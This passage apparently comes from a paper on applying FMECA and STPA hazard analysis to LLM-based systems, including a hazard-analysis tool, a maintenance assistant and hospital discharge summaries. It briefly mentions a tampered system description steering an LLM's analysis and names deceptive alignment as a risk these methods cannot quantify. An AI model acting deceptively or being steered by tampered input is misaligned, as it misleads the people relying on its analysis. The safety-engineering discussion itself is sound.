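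*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, results that silently come from different model versions, and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. A tampered system description could also steer the whole analysis. A team that relied on the tool might get a list of hazards but be unable to reconstruct how the model produced it.

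### What an FMECA can recover

Defenders of FMECA can reply that many of these examples show careless use of the method. The late requirements in the image study would appear in a process FMEA that included the step "hand over the filtering requirements" and applied the guide word "late" to it. The analysts missed them because their steps covered only the filtering of data. The method already has ways to look beyond single parts, and each finds different failures.

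Interface rows let the analysis catch bad exchanges between two known parts. For the maintenance assistant, a row for the link between the document store and the model could list the failure mode "an outdated procedure arrives as current" and the control "block any document past its expiry date". The AI-FMEA by Pan and colleagues already has such a row for information that gets lost between agents. The number of rows can grow quickly, since ten parts have 45 possible pairs, although most pairs exchange nothing. Interface rows would still miss the hospital managers' loop, in which every exchange is accurate but the managers draw the wrong conclusion from the count of corrections.

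A higher-level analysis captures correlated failures if someone measures them. A row for the whole checking system can record that both checkers miss 5.3% of errors, and the network level of the four-level AI-FMEA allows such rows. But the row won't show the shared cause, so the hospital would need a fault tree or an investigation of the missed cases to find the unreadable letters.

A hazard analysis before the FMECA can identify some of the harms caused by systems that work as specified. If clinicians start from the hazard "a patient takes a medicine that the hospital stopped", they will probably notice that the function specified for the draft is incomplete before anyone counts an error. Step Zero, added to the ML FMEA in 2026, serves this purpose. STPA could also be the earlier analysis, and the team would then score its unsafe control actions as rows in the FMECA.

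These additions don't supply a frequency for deceptive alignment, and a worksheet for a system that rewrites itself is valid only until the next update. They also depend on someone thinking of the right interface, level or harm, and they make the analysis longer. The image study took 10 to 12 hours to analyze one stage incompletely by one method, so a hospital with only a few days will have to choose among them. For the discharge summaries, it could spend the first day on the control diagram, which shows which rows the worksheet needs, and use the fault tree only for outcomes that could kill or disable a patient.
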